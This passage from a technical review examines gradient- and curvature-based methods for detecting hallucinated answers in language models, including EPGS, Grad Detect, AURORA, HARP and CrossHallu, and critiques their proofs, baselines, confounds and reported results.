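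The third step simplifies the calculation the most, and it also removes the training data from it. In a model with two weights, for example, the data might fix the first firmly (a variance of 0.01) but leave the second loose (a variance of 1). An answer with gradient (3, 1) would then have an epistemic variance of 1.09, and one with gradient (1, 3) would have 9.01, but the isotropic score is 10 for both. The isotropic score measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in the weights, whether or not the data constrain those weights.

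Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Developers rarely release their training data, so anyone estimating Σ has to use a substitute text collection, which makes the model look too certain about the topics in that collection. They showed this with a small text classifier trained on 20 newsgroups. Covariances estimated from one group of topics gave rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the ranking from all topics. Equal covariance, which uses no data, reached 0.98. They add that in very large models, the damping others use to stabilise covariance estimates already pushes those estimates towards the uniform form.

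### Checks against sampled posteriors

Grünefeld and colleagues compared ‖g‖² with the true epistemic variance in networks small enough to sample the posterior directly, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. On six artificial classification problems, such as separating points that lie in interleaved spirals, they found rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.99. Replacing equal covariance with an estimate based on measured curvature barely improved these correlations, but it raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97 in a regression problem with a curved target.

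The correlation also varied with model size. On a problem with concentric rings, it was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, as low as 0.66 for mid-sized networks, and 0.87 at about a million parameters. In a second series, with models of up to 67 million parameters, every correlation was at least 0.96, but the reference was a variational approximation that treats the weights as independent, so it already included part of the isotropic assumption. The language models in the next experiment had between one billion and about fourteen billion parameters, so the case for them rests on extrapolation from much smaller models.

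### Results on factual questions

Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict correct answers, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4, all compressed to save memory. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers facts with a definite answer, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The researchers used a language model to check whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

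| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gradient norm alone performed close to chance on TriviaQA and slightly better on TruthfulQA, where it was statistically indistinguishable from P(True) and semantic entropy. Combining it with the output variance beat every baseline on TruthfulQA, but most of that success came from the variance. Adding the gradient raised AUROC on TruthfulQA by about 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054) and gave no measurable improvement on TriviaQA.

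The scores are unsupervised, but to evaluate each method, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to labelled answers. With a single score, the labels determine only whether a high value counts for or against an answer. With two scores, they also determine how much weight each gets, an advantage no baseline had.

The gradient carries different information from the model's self-assessment, since its rank correlation with P(True) was only about −0.2. One backward pass took around a tenth of a second per answer, while the methods that sample extra answers took between 3 and 11 seconds, though the output variance requires even less computation than the gradient.

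Even the small benefit disappeared when the classifier was applied to a new model. Trained on three models and tested on the fourth, a classifier using the gradient norm scored an average of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. On Phi-4 it scored 0.37 and 0.40, so the rule learned from the other three models tended to label true answers as false and false answers as true. Dividing the gradient norm by the size of the weights did not help.

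One possible reason is that the probability gradient is small for answers with either very low or very high probability. Large gradients will therefore mark errors in a model whose errors have middling probabilities, but correct answers in a model whose errors have tiny ones.

Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the TriviaQA result was weak because a model may be equally confident in the facts and the distortions it has memorised, which would make uncertainty nearly useless for factual recall. That seems too strong, because *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on TriviaQA for a method based on token probabilities, across six models that include Llama 2 7B. Prompts and marking schemes differ between the studies, but a gap this wide suggests that the output probabilities held much more information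 about correctness than the gradient experiment extracted.

### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew and colleagues propose a different property, curvature. They want to detect stubborn errors, which a model repeats confidently, so they need something that differs between two answers with equally high probability.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how the loss on an answer curves as the weights change. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Older work on generalisation associated flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, with patterns that hold up on new data. The flat-versus-sharp hypothesis is that a fact that appeared in many training contexts is supported by many overlapping features and so lies in a flat minimum, while a persistent error comes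 from memorising a few noisy examples and lies in a sharp one.

Calculating the Hessian for every answer would take too much computation, so Liew and colleagues use a substitute called embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS).

1. The model answers the question, and a separate tagging program picks out the named entity. Only the entity's tokens count towards the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient for the last transformer block, g_clean.
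3. The program adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens at the input, and computes the gradient for the same answer again, giving g_noisy.
4. The score is the length of the first gradient multiplied by a measure of how far the direction has turned:

S = ‖g_clean‖ · (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

A high score means the answer may be wrong. The second factor is 0 if noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 1 if noise rotates it by 90 degrees.

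### How well the sharpness score works

The main test covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (queries from Google search) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The correctness labels came from BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.69 to 0.77 on SQuAD, 0.70 to 0.77 on Natural Questions and 0.89 to 0.97 on SVAMP.

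EPGS's lead depends on how answers are marked. When the researchers used word overlap instead, EPGS came first in 6 of the 12 combinations. They attribute this to the stricter measure penalising valid paraphrases. That is plausible, but a looser measure can also pass a wrong answer that resembles the right one. One of their own examples has a questionable label. Asked which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school, the model answered "GED". The reference answer was "elementary school education certificate", so the answer counted as a stubborn hallucination, and it received the highest score of the five examples shown.

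Results were similar in further tests on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, where EPGS ranked first in six of nine combinations. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.66 to 0.70, while two methods based on hidden states scored below 0.40.

To isolate errors that the model repeats, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers mostly agreed. The next table compares EPGS with the best of the six alternatives on each set.

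| Model | Questions | EPGS | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 (semantic entropy) |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 (P(False)) |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 (discrete semantic entropy) |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 (discrete semantic entropy) |

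EPGS scored highest everywhere, but by a wide margin only on SQuAD. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, so it would have scored about 0.5 if the filter had removed all such disagreement. With Llama 3 on Natural Questions it scored 0.71, and its discrete version scored 0.76. The "stubborn" set therefore still contained differences in confidence, and a score that follows confidence could use them.

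None of the six alternatives is simply the probability that the model gave to the entity in its answer, so a comparison with confidence itself is missing. On Natural Questions, the semantic token clustering paper found that plain probability reached 0.73 for Llama 2 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3 8B. EPGS reached 0.70 and 0.77 on the same dataset. The set-ups differ too much to tell which method is better, but plain probability, which takes a forward pass, may perform about as well as EPGS, which takes two backward passes.

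### Does the theorem support the score?

Liew and colleagues offer a proof that links noise in the input to curvature. Noise in the embeddings shifts the hidden state h that enters the last block by some amount Δh. A weight matrix W then produces W(h + Δh). The clean hidden state would produce the same output if the matrix changed by

ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

so they treat the noise as equivalent to a shift ν in the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and after a small shift it is approximately Hν, where H is the Hessian. Hence

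‖g_noisy‖ ≲ λmax ‖ν‖

The theorem behind EPGS assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, where the clean gradient is zero. If that were true, every answer would score zero, because the clean gradient's length is one of the score's two factors. In practice the clean gradient is not zero, because training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text, and the gradient for one particular answer vanishes only if the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

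The inequality is also limited because it rules out a large gradient in a flat basin but doesn't guarantee one in a sharp basin, which would be more useful. Suppose one answer has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, and another has a curvature of 5 in both. A shift of 0.1 along the second direction gives the first answer a gradient of 0.1 and the second a gradient of 0.5. The first answer has the sharper basin but the smaller gradient because the shift was not along its steep direction.

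A weight change matched to a perturbation of the layer's input produces the same output, and therefore the same loss, but the weight gradients can differ. A weight gradient also depends on the layer's input, which is h + Δh when the input is perturbed and h when the weights are changed.

Finally, the theorem limits the length of the noisy gradient, which does not appear in the score. Liew and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a large random change to a gradient will probably be at right angles to it, so a large change should also alter the gradient's direction. That is reasonable in a space with so many dimensions, but it means that the second factor can hardly grow once the change is ten times as long as the clean gradient. The factor is already 0.90 at that point, up from 0.29 when the two are equally long. With enough noise, the score is therefore close to ‖g_clean‖, the ordinary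 gradient norm, which mostly follows confidence.

At the default setting, the total length of the noise was 8 times that of the original embeddings in Llama 2, 14 times in Llama 3 and 47 times in Mistral. A question with that much noise added has presumably lost its meaning, and a derivation based on small changes does not apply to it. Liew and colleagues take the method's tolerance of such noise as evidence that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss landscape. The simpler reading is that the method's results come mostly from the clean gradient and the noise contributes little.

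### What the ablations suggest

The ablations, which changed one component at a time, support both readings to some extent. On TriviaQA, varying the noise a thousandfold changed AUROC by less than 0.02, and replacing the noise with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt ("I just drank a coffee.") gave nearly the same results. Both findings are consistent with a score dominated by the clean gradient.

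On the other datasets the perturbation mattered more. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level, which contradicts the paper's statement that performance varies by less than 2%. The default level was the worst of the four tried. (Another row of the same comparison, for the neutral instruction "Please answer this:", matches the row for embedding noise to four decimal places in all six columns. Two different perturbations would hardly do that, so one row is probably a copying mistake.)

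The best evidence that the gradients reflect more than confidence comes from changing the layer. When they were taken from the output matrix instead of the last block, AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.76 to 0.58 for Llama 2 and from 0.81 to 0.75 for Llama 3. On SQuAD it fell to between 0.46 and 0.55. Gradient length follows confidence most directly in the output matrix, so the last block evidently contributes something that the output matrix does not. It is unknown whether this comes from the gradient's length or its turning, because the paper never scores the two separately.

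Masking every token except the entity had a mixed effect. Without the mask, the score for Llama 2 fell by eight points on Natural Questions but by less than one on TriviaQA, where answers are short anyway. When Llama 3 picked the entities instead of the tagging program, the scores for Llama 2 rose on SQuAD and Natural Questions but fell on TriviaQA. When Llama 3 was also the model under test, this method scored lower on TriviaQA and SQuAD than using no mask.

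### Measured curvature

Liew and colleagues also measured λmax (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) directly, and faults in the proof would not affect these measurements. They estimated it for 50 correct answers and 50 stubborn errors by Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, all with a probability above 80%. It had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score and was on average 2.5 times larger for the errors than for the correct answers.

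This is good evidence that the score follows curvature, at least for one model and 100 answers, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because curvature also follows confidence. If only two tokens have appreciable probability, π and 1 − π, the largest curvature at the output matrix is 2π(1 − π)‖h‖². An answer with a probability of 0.86 then has 2.5 times the curvature of one with a probability of 0.95, and both pass the 80% filter. Differences in confidence could therefore explain the whole gap between facts and errors. A convincing test would match each error with a fact of the same probability and compare their curvatures.

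Liew and colleagues acknowledge that models often learn rare facts by rote, so these facts could also have sharp basins, and the detector could wrongly flag them as false. They consider such caution desirable where mistakes have serious consequences. But it would make the detector least reliable on obscure topics, where models also most often fail to recall what they have stored.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) found that factual recall, like memorised text, relies on weight directions with low curvature and gets worse when researchers remove them. This complicates the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the study measured the curvature of a model's overall loss, not of its loss on one answer. A direction that matters to very few texts can look flat overall and still be steep for those few. But the result suggests that ordinary facts resemble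 memorised material more than they would if knowledge were always flat and errors always sharp.

A more general objection is that sharpness depends on how a network is parameterized. Dinh and others showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights of some networks can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any output. Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within a single model whose weights stay fixed. That resolves the objection for those comparisons, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold set on one model to suit another.

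### Why the two studies disagree about factual recall

On TriviaQA, gradients were almost useless in one study and outperformed every alternative in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this, some probably more than others.

The two methods differ most in the quantities they measure. Grünefeld and colleagues square the length of the probability gradient, which is short when confidence is very high or very low. Liew and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, which keeps growing as confidence falls, and multiply it by the effect of noise.

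The two methods also differentiate with respect to different weights. Grünefeld and colleagues use all of them, including the output matrix, whose gradient is often far larger than a typical layer's. The layer test in the EPGS paper suggests that including this matrix could hurt performance. EPGS scored 0.58 on TriviaQA when it used only the output matrix of Llama 2, close to the 0.60 that Grünefeld and colleagues obtained with their version of the same model.

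Entity masking explains little here, because it affected TriviaQA only slightly. The selection of stubborn errors doesn't explain much either, because EPGS did better on the full question set than on the selected one.

The baseline results suggest that the experiments themselves differed. Semantic entropy averaged 0.55 on TriviaQA for Grünefeld and colleagues, but 0.71 to 0.77 in the EPGS paper and 0.79 on average across the tasks that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Something about the models, prompts or marking in the first study made uncertainty in general a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The Grünefeld and EPGS studies share only one model, Llama 2 7B, and Grünefeld and colleagues used a compressed version tuned for chat. Liang and colleagues complain that papers compare their results even though they define a correct answer differently. The two findings are therefore compatible,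 and neither study shows how the other's score would have performed on the same answers.

### Gradients along a reasoning trace

Models that reason before answering can be measured at many more points. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) computed the squared norm of the probability gradient at every step of a model's written reasoning, along with output variance and entropy. They computed each measure for two targets, the next token of the reasoning and the model's final answer, which gave six series of numbers per trace.

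Each series yielded five features: its average over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope of a line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. A classifier trained on all 30 features predicted whether the final answer was correct. Training the classifier requires labels, so the experiment tests whether the signal exists, not how well an unsupervised detector would work.

Logistic regression reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.80.

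How well gradients worked on their own varied by model. On GSM8K, the gradients of the reasoning steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen 3, while entropy alone gave 0.72 for both. Gradients beat entropy for three of the five models on GSM8K and for none on ProntoQA. Gradients did worse when the final answer was the target, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.68 on GSM8K.

When the final answer was wrong, the reasoning steps tended to have longer gradients than in correct traces, but the answer had a shorter one. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model took poorly supported steps to a wrong answer that its training data supported rather well. If that is right, a detector that flags answers with long gradients would tend to miss wrong answers.

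Another explanation is that the wrong answers were longer. For models without a marked reasoning section, the researchers counted the last paragraph as the answer, and averaging over more tokens makes the gradient smaller even if each token is equally uncertain. Longer answers don't reduce the average output variance in the same way, which would fit the finding that most other measures were higher for wrong traces. Comparing answers of equal length would show whether length explains the result.

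Changes over time also distinguished correct from incorrect traces, though less consistently. Uncertainty generally fell faster in traces that ended correctly, as the abstract reports, but the discussion section describes a steeper slope as a sign of error. The pattern reversed for the gradients of the reasoning steps in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, the two models trained specifically to reason.

In one example, Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another. It correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%, but then reported their ratio instead of the difference the question called for. The uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens where the model chose the ratio. But the largest peaks, both in that trace and in a correct one shown beside it, came at the start of the reasoning and at the "Final Answer" heading,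 where no error could have occurred.

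## Classifiers trained on gradients to tell correct answers from false ones

A classifier trained on the gradients of labelled answers can learn whichever pattern separates true answers from false ones, so researchers don't need a hypothesis about why false answers would have unusual gradients. But the pattern may reflect how hard the question is, or whether the model wrote the answer itself, rather than whether the answer is true. Two methods from June 2026, Grad Detect and AURORA, are each vulnerable to one of these confounds.

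The idea goes back at least to 2024, when Hu, Zhang and colleagues published *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*. They compared how a model processes an answer with and without the question, reasoning that a hallucinated answer depends less on the question. They trained a classifier on embeddings and gradients from that comparison. The two newer methods use the gradients of weights throughout the network.

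### How Grad Detect works

Kamat and colleagues build their detector on fixed-reply gradients, in five steps.

1. The model answers a set of questions by greedy decoding, and another language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or "did not answer".
2. For each question, the researchers compute the gradient for "Sure" or "Unfortunately". They keep the gradient of only one weight matrix per layer, the down-projection, which is the second of the pair of matrices in each block.
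3. They average these gradients within each class. Every layer then has a reference gradient for correct answers, one for incorrect answers and one for refusals.
4. For a new question, they compute the same kind of gradient and measure its cosine similarity to each reference, layer by layer. A model with 28 layers yields 84 numbers.
5. A small transformer reads these numbers and predicts the class.

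Cosine similarity ignores length, so the detector uses only the direction of the gradient.

The tests covered eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and PopQA (facts about little-known people and things). Kamat and colleagues balanced the classes, so guessing would be right half the time. Grad Detect separated correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy, and answered questions from declined ones with 94% to 99% accuracy.

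The next table averages the TriviaQA results for correct versus incorrect answers over the eleven models.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad Detect | 75.8% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 71.4% | 0.78 |
| Confidence (highest token probability) | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Activation probe on the last layer | 67.8% | 0.73 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 60.0% | 0.64 |
| Perplexity (average loss per token) | 56.6% | 0.60 |
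| Asking the model whether it is right | 51.3% | 0.54 |

Grad Detect ranked first for every model. On one of the 3-billion-parameter models, it took 92 milliseconds per question, compared with 45 for an ordinary forward pass and 450 for semantic entropy.

### Claims that the tables do not support

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. Kamat and colleagues write that Grad Detect beats semantic entropy by 10 to 12 points of accuracy, but in their table the lead is between 3.2 and 5.8 points. They also write that activation probing outperforms all output-level methods by 2 to 6 points, but the probe scored below plain confidence for all eleven models, on both accuracy and AUROC.

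That second error matters because the paper uses the probe to argue that gradients hold information that activations lack. A probe that can't match the model's top token probability is a poor test of what activations hold. The probe also used only the last layer, while the gradient classifier used every layer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes on many layers of three Qwen3 models and found that the best layer was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end.

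The abstract also states that the last five layers concentrate over 97% of the discriminative signal. The evidence is that a classifier restricted to those layers keeps 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, but one restricted to the first five layers keeps 96% to 97%. These percentages include accuracy due to chance. Random guessing, which is right half the time, would keep about two thirds of the full accuracy. Counting only accuracy above chance, the last five layers of Qwen2.5 3B retain 96% of the full result and the first five retain 92%, so the signal is hardly concentrated in any part of the model.

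Nor can this kind of test easily locate it, because gradients near the input also reflect what the later layers do.

The figures are also surprisingly regular. For all eleven models, accuracy on TruthfulQA is 0.3 or 0.4 points lower than on TriviaQA, and accuracy on SciQ is about two points lower. The TruthfulQA gap ought to vary more from model to model, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. Even if all of them were used for testing, chance alone would typically move an accuracy of 75% by about 1.5 points. The paper doesn't explain the regularity, and the exact numbers deserve caution until another group reproduces them.

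### A score that does not depend on the answer

Grad Detect computes the loss on a fixed reply rather than on the model's answer, which only determines the label that the classifier has to predict.

The last layer shows what the similarity scores then measure. Suppose the fixed reply is a single token. In that layer, only the position just before the reply affects the loss, so the gradient of the down-projection is g ⊗ a, where a is the matrix's input and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product with an average over N labelled questions is

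(1/N) Σᵢ (g · gᵢ)(a · aᵢ)

A new question therefore scores high against the "correct" reference if its activations and backward vector resemble those of questions the model has answered correctly. The answer affects the score indirectly, because g depends on the probability of every possible first token, including the one the model is about to produce. But the formula does not compare complete answers with each other.

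A detector of this kind can do well just by recognising hard questions. Suppose half of a test set concerns famous bands, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half concerns obscure ones, where it is right 30% of the time. A detector that flagged every question about an obscure band, without using the answers, would catch 87.5% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 25% of the right ones. Its AUROC would be 0.81, which is within the range Grad Detect achieved.

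The result would still be useful, because a system that predicts failure could look up the answer or decline to give one. It would also be some evidence about whether the model has the knowledge.

Another result in the paper is consistent with Grad Detect measuring difficulty. Kamat and colleagues trained separate classifiers on twelve combinations of fixed replies and reference classes, and accuracy varied by less than two points. They conclude that the signal is a robust property of how the question and the model interact. That seems right, and a measure of difficulty would be just as robust.

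The success with refusals has a simpler explanation. "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the gradient on that word should differ when the model is about to decline. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, the probability of the word itself. Once the model has answered, it is clear from the text whether it declined.

### AURORA's hypothetical weight updates

AURORA includes an answer in the loss. Zhang and colleagues examine how the model's weights would change in a training step that makes a given question–answer pair more likely, and they expect false answers to require a more lopsided change.

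They attach LoRA adapters with matrices A and B to the model, and run one forward and one backward pass on the question and answer. The change to a weight matrix W is then approximately

δW = (∇_B L) A + B (∇_A L)

B starts at zero, which removes the second term, so δW is initially the ordinary gradient of the weight matrix, projected onto a few random directions (16 in the main experiments) and rescaled. AURORA computes the matrix this update would produce, W′ = W − γδW, where γ sets the step size, and compares it with W in two ways, without ever applying the update.

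The first comparison is row by row. Each row of W′ points in a slightly different direction from the same row of W, and the cosine of the angle between them records how far it has turned. AURORA summarises all these cosines by their skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is:

skewness = average of ((cos θᵢ − μ)/σ)³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines. Suppose that 99 rows out of 100 do not turn at all, with a cosine of 1, and the last one turns until its cosine is 0.9. The skewness is then about −10. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case as a high positive skew, which gets the sign backwards, although their classifier can learn either sign. They compute the same measure for the columns.

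The other comparison uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are directions at right angles to one another, and S is a diagonal matrix that records how strongly W stretches each direction. AURORA keeps the 128 strongest directions and computes S̃ = UᵀW′V. If the update only stretched W along its existing directions, S̃ would be diagonal too. The rotation ratio measures how far it is from that:

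ρ = 500 · ‖off-diagonal part of S̃‖ / ‖S̃‖

However, the rotation ratio largely measures the norm of the gradient. Substituting W′ into the formula gives S̃ = S − γUᵀδWV. Since S is diagonal, all the off-diagonal entries of S̃ come from the update. The ratio's denominator hardly changes, because the ratio is at most about 0.002 before it is multiplied by 500. Doubling the gradient's norm therefore nearly doubles the rotation ratio, and the norm depends mostly on the probability of the answer. Doubling a small update leaves skewness almost unchanged, however.

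Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with 16 layers of 4,096 units on 8,000 question–answer pairs per dataset. The network takes as input the skewness and rotation measures for all the chosen matrices. A network of this size has around 250 million weights.

To see what each measure contributes, they trained a detector for Gemma 3 12B on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated responses, and tested it on that dataset and three others. Using only the rotation ratio instead of all the measures lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 97.5% on HaluEval, and from 89.1% to 84.6% on average over the four datasets. The rotation ratio, which follows probability, was thus nearly sufficient on the training dataset, while skewness helped with transfer. The experiments don't compare the detector with the probability of the answer, so we don't know how much of this accuracy a forward pass alone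 would have given.

### Gradients against activations

The strongest rival in the AURORA experiments, *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), uses activations. It applies singular value decomposition to the model's output matrix and keeps the roughly 5% of directions that have almost no effect on the matrix's output. *HARP* calls these directions the reasoning subspace, on the theory that the model uses them for intermediate work that doesn't directly affect the next token. A small two-layer network scores the part of each token's final hidden state that lies in these directions, and the answer's score is the highest of its token scores.

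HARP may use information that gradients carry only weakly. The backward pass starts from Wᵀr, where W is the output matrix, and this vector has almost no component in directions that W maps to nearly zero. A gradient also contains each layer's activations, which could still hold the information, but the backward vector would add little to it.

In its own experiments, HARP reached an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B, while Grad Detect reached 0.86 with the same model and dataset. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and marking schemes. HARP's test set also included every question for which none of ten sampled answers was right, and a detector can recognise such questions by their difficulty. But perplexity, one of the simplest baselines, scored 0.83 in the HARP experiment and only 0.61 in the Grad Detect experiment. The Grad Detect study allowed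 answers of up to 512 tokens, and a few doubtful words have little effect on perplexity when it is averaged over a long answer. Its baselines may therefore have been unusually weak, which would weaken the case for gradients.

Zhang and colleagues tested AURORA and HARP on the same 10,000 question–answer pairs from each of HaluEval, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers.

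When the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, HARP had a higher average than AURORA for all four models. The gap ranged from less than 0.1 points for Gemma to 1.8 points for Qwen. AURORA scored higher in four of the sixteen individual comparisons.

The main claim for AURORA is about transfer to other datasets. The paper's averages include the dataset used for training, so the next table averages only the three others. Each cell gives HARP's balanced accuracy first and AURORA's second.

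| Trained on | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.83 |

AURORA has a large advantage after training on HaluEval. In the other rows the two methods are close, except that HARP is clearly ahead for Qwen3 after training on SQuAD. For the fourth model, Gemma 3 12B, AURORA's average is one to seven points higher than HARP's for every training dataset. HARP does better in nine of the twelve transfers to HaluEval. For example, it scores 0.80 against AURORA's 0.67 when the detectors for Ministral are trained on HotpotQA.

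The decision threshold is one reason even this modest advantage is uncertain. AURORA used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while baselines used their best threshold unless the original paper specified one, and HARP's paper specifies 0.5. If all of a detector's scores shift upwards on a new dataset, its balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall even though it still ranks answers well. AUROC depends only on the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

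They also chose the number of singular directions and the size of the classifier based partly on accuracy on the other datasets. When comparing individual measures, they report the highest accuracy on the test sets themselves. Someone applying the detector to new kinds of questions would have no labelled answers to tune it with.

### Who wrote the false answers

AURORA's formal description refers to answers generated by a language model, but that model may not be the one under test. The dataset table in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) lists ChatGPT as the source of HaluEval's pairs. The AURORA paper does not say who wrote the false answers for HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD. HotpotQA and TriviaQA were published with only correct answers, so someone must have added the false ones.

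The experiment on model size suggests that the tested models did not write the answers. Zhang and colleagues used one test set for nine models with between 0.8 and 70 billion parameters, so at most one of them could have produced any given answer. The detector's accuracy hardly depended on size, at 95.7% for the smallest model and 96.9% for the largest. If the detector relied on what each model knew, it should have done much worse with the smallest, unless the prompt included a passage with the answer. A difference in writing style between correct and false answers would be detectable from the gradients of both models.

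The transfer results support the same conclusion. HaluEval takes its question-answering items from HotpotQA, so its questions should resemble the training questions of a HotpotQA detector more closely than TriviaQA's do. Yet for the three models in the table, AURORA detectors trained on HotpotQA scored 0.97 to 0.98 on TriviaQA and only 0.56 to 0.67 on HaluEval. HARP showed the same pattern, with 0.92 to 0.99 on TriviaQA and 0.65 to 0.80 on HaluEval. Similarity between questions evidently doesn't explain the transfer to TriviaQA. The most likely explanation is that the false answers for HotpotQA and TriviaQA were produced in a similar way, and that ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval look different.

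If one group of answers comes from people and the other from a language model, the two will differ in length, phrasing and probability. All of these affect the gradient, so gradients would be well suited to detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues support their theory by showing that fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on hallucinated answers rotates its weights more than fine-tuning on correct ones, but training on any unfamiliar text would probably have the same effect.

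Hussain and Kantarcioglu found evidence of this problem across the field. They tested 22 detectors, none of them based on weight gradients, on six datasets and up to twelve models. On HaluEval, a score that only measured word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model. However, this score needs the reference answer, which a real detector would not have. Their prompts also contained both the correct and the false answer, and the AURORA paper does not describe using this set-up.

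The results on freely written answers are more informative. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, two activation probes trained on labels averaged an AUROC of 0.88 across the models, while every method without labels scored near chance. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A high score on prepared answers is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect a model's own errors.

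Even if style played no part, AURORA's results would not cover the case a user cares about, in which a model says one thing while its weights support another. If a model recognises a false answer as false, that would be evidence that it has the knowledge, but the false answers in this test were written by ChatGPT, not by the model reading them.

### Transfer between languages and subjects

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer on answers that the models wrote themselves. Six models answered questions from TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and questions from HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o marked the answers. The features came from hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The feature called "mean probability gradient" is the average change in the highest token probability from one step to the next and does not use weight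 gradients.

The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, alongside the result of a detector trained on the same dataset as the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | After transfer | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.68 |
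| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Translating the questions lowered the detectors' scores by 12 to 13 points on average. If the detectors had learned which questions are hard, and the same questions are hard in both languages, the drop should have been smaller. Much of what they learned appears to be specific to the language.

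Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors trained in one language scored 0.43 or 0.44 in the other, so they ranked false answers above true ones slightly more often than not. For Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English did as well on Arabic (0.78) as the one trained on Arabic. The Phi-4-mini result contradicts the paper's statement that transfer between languages lowered performance for every model.

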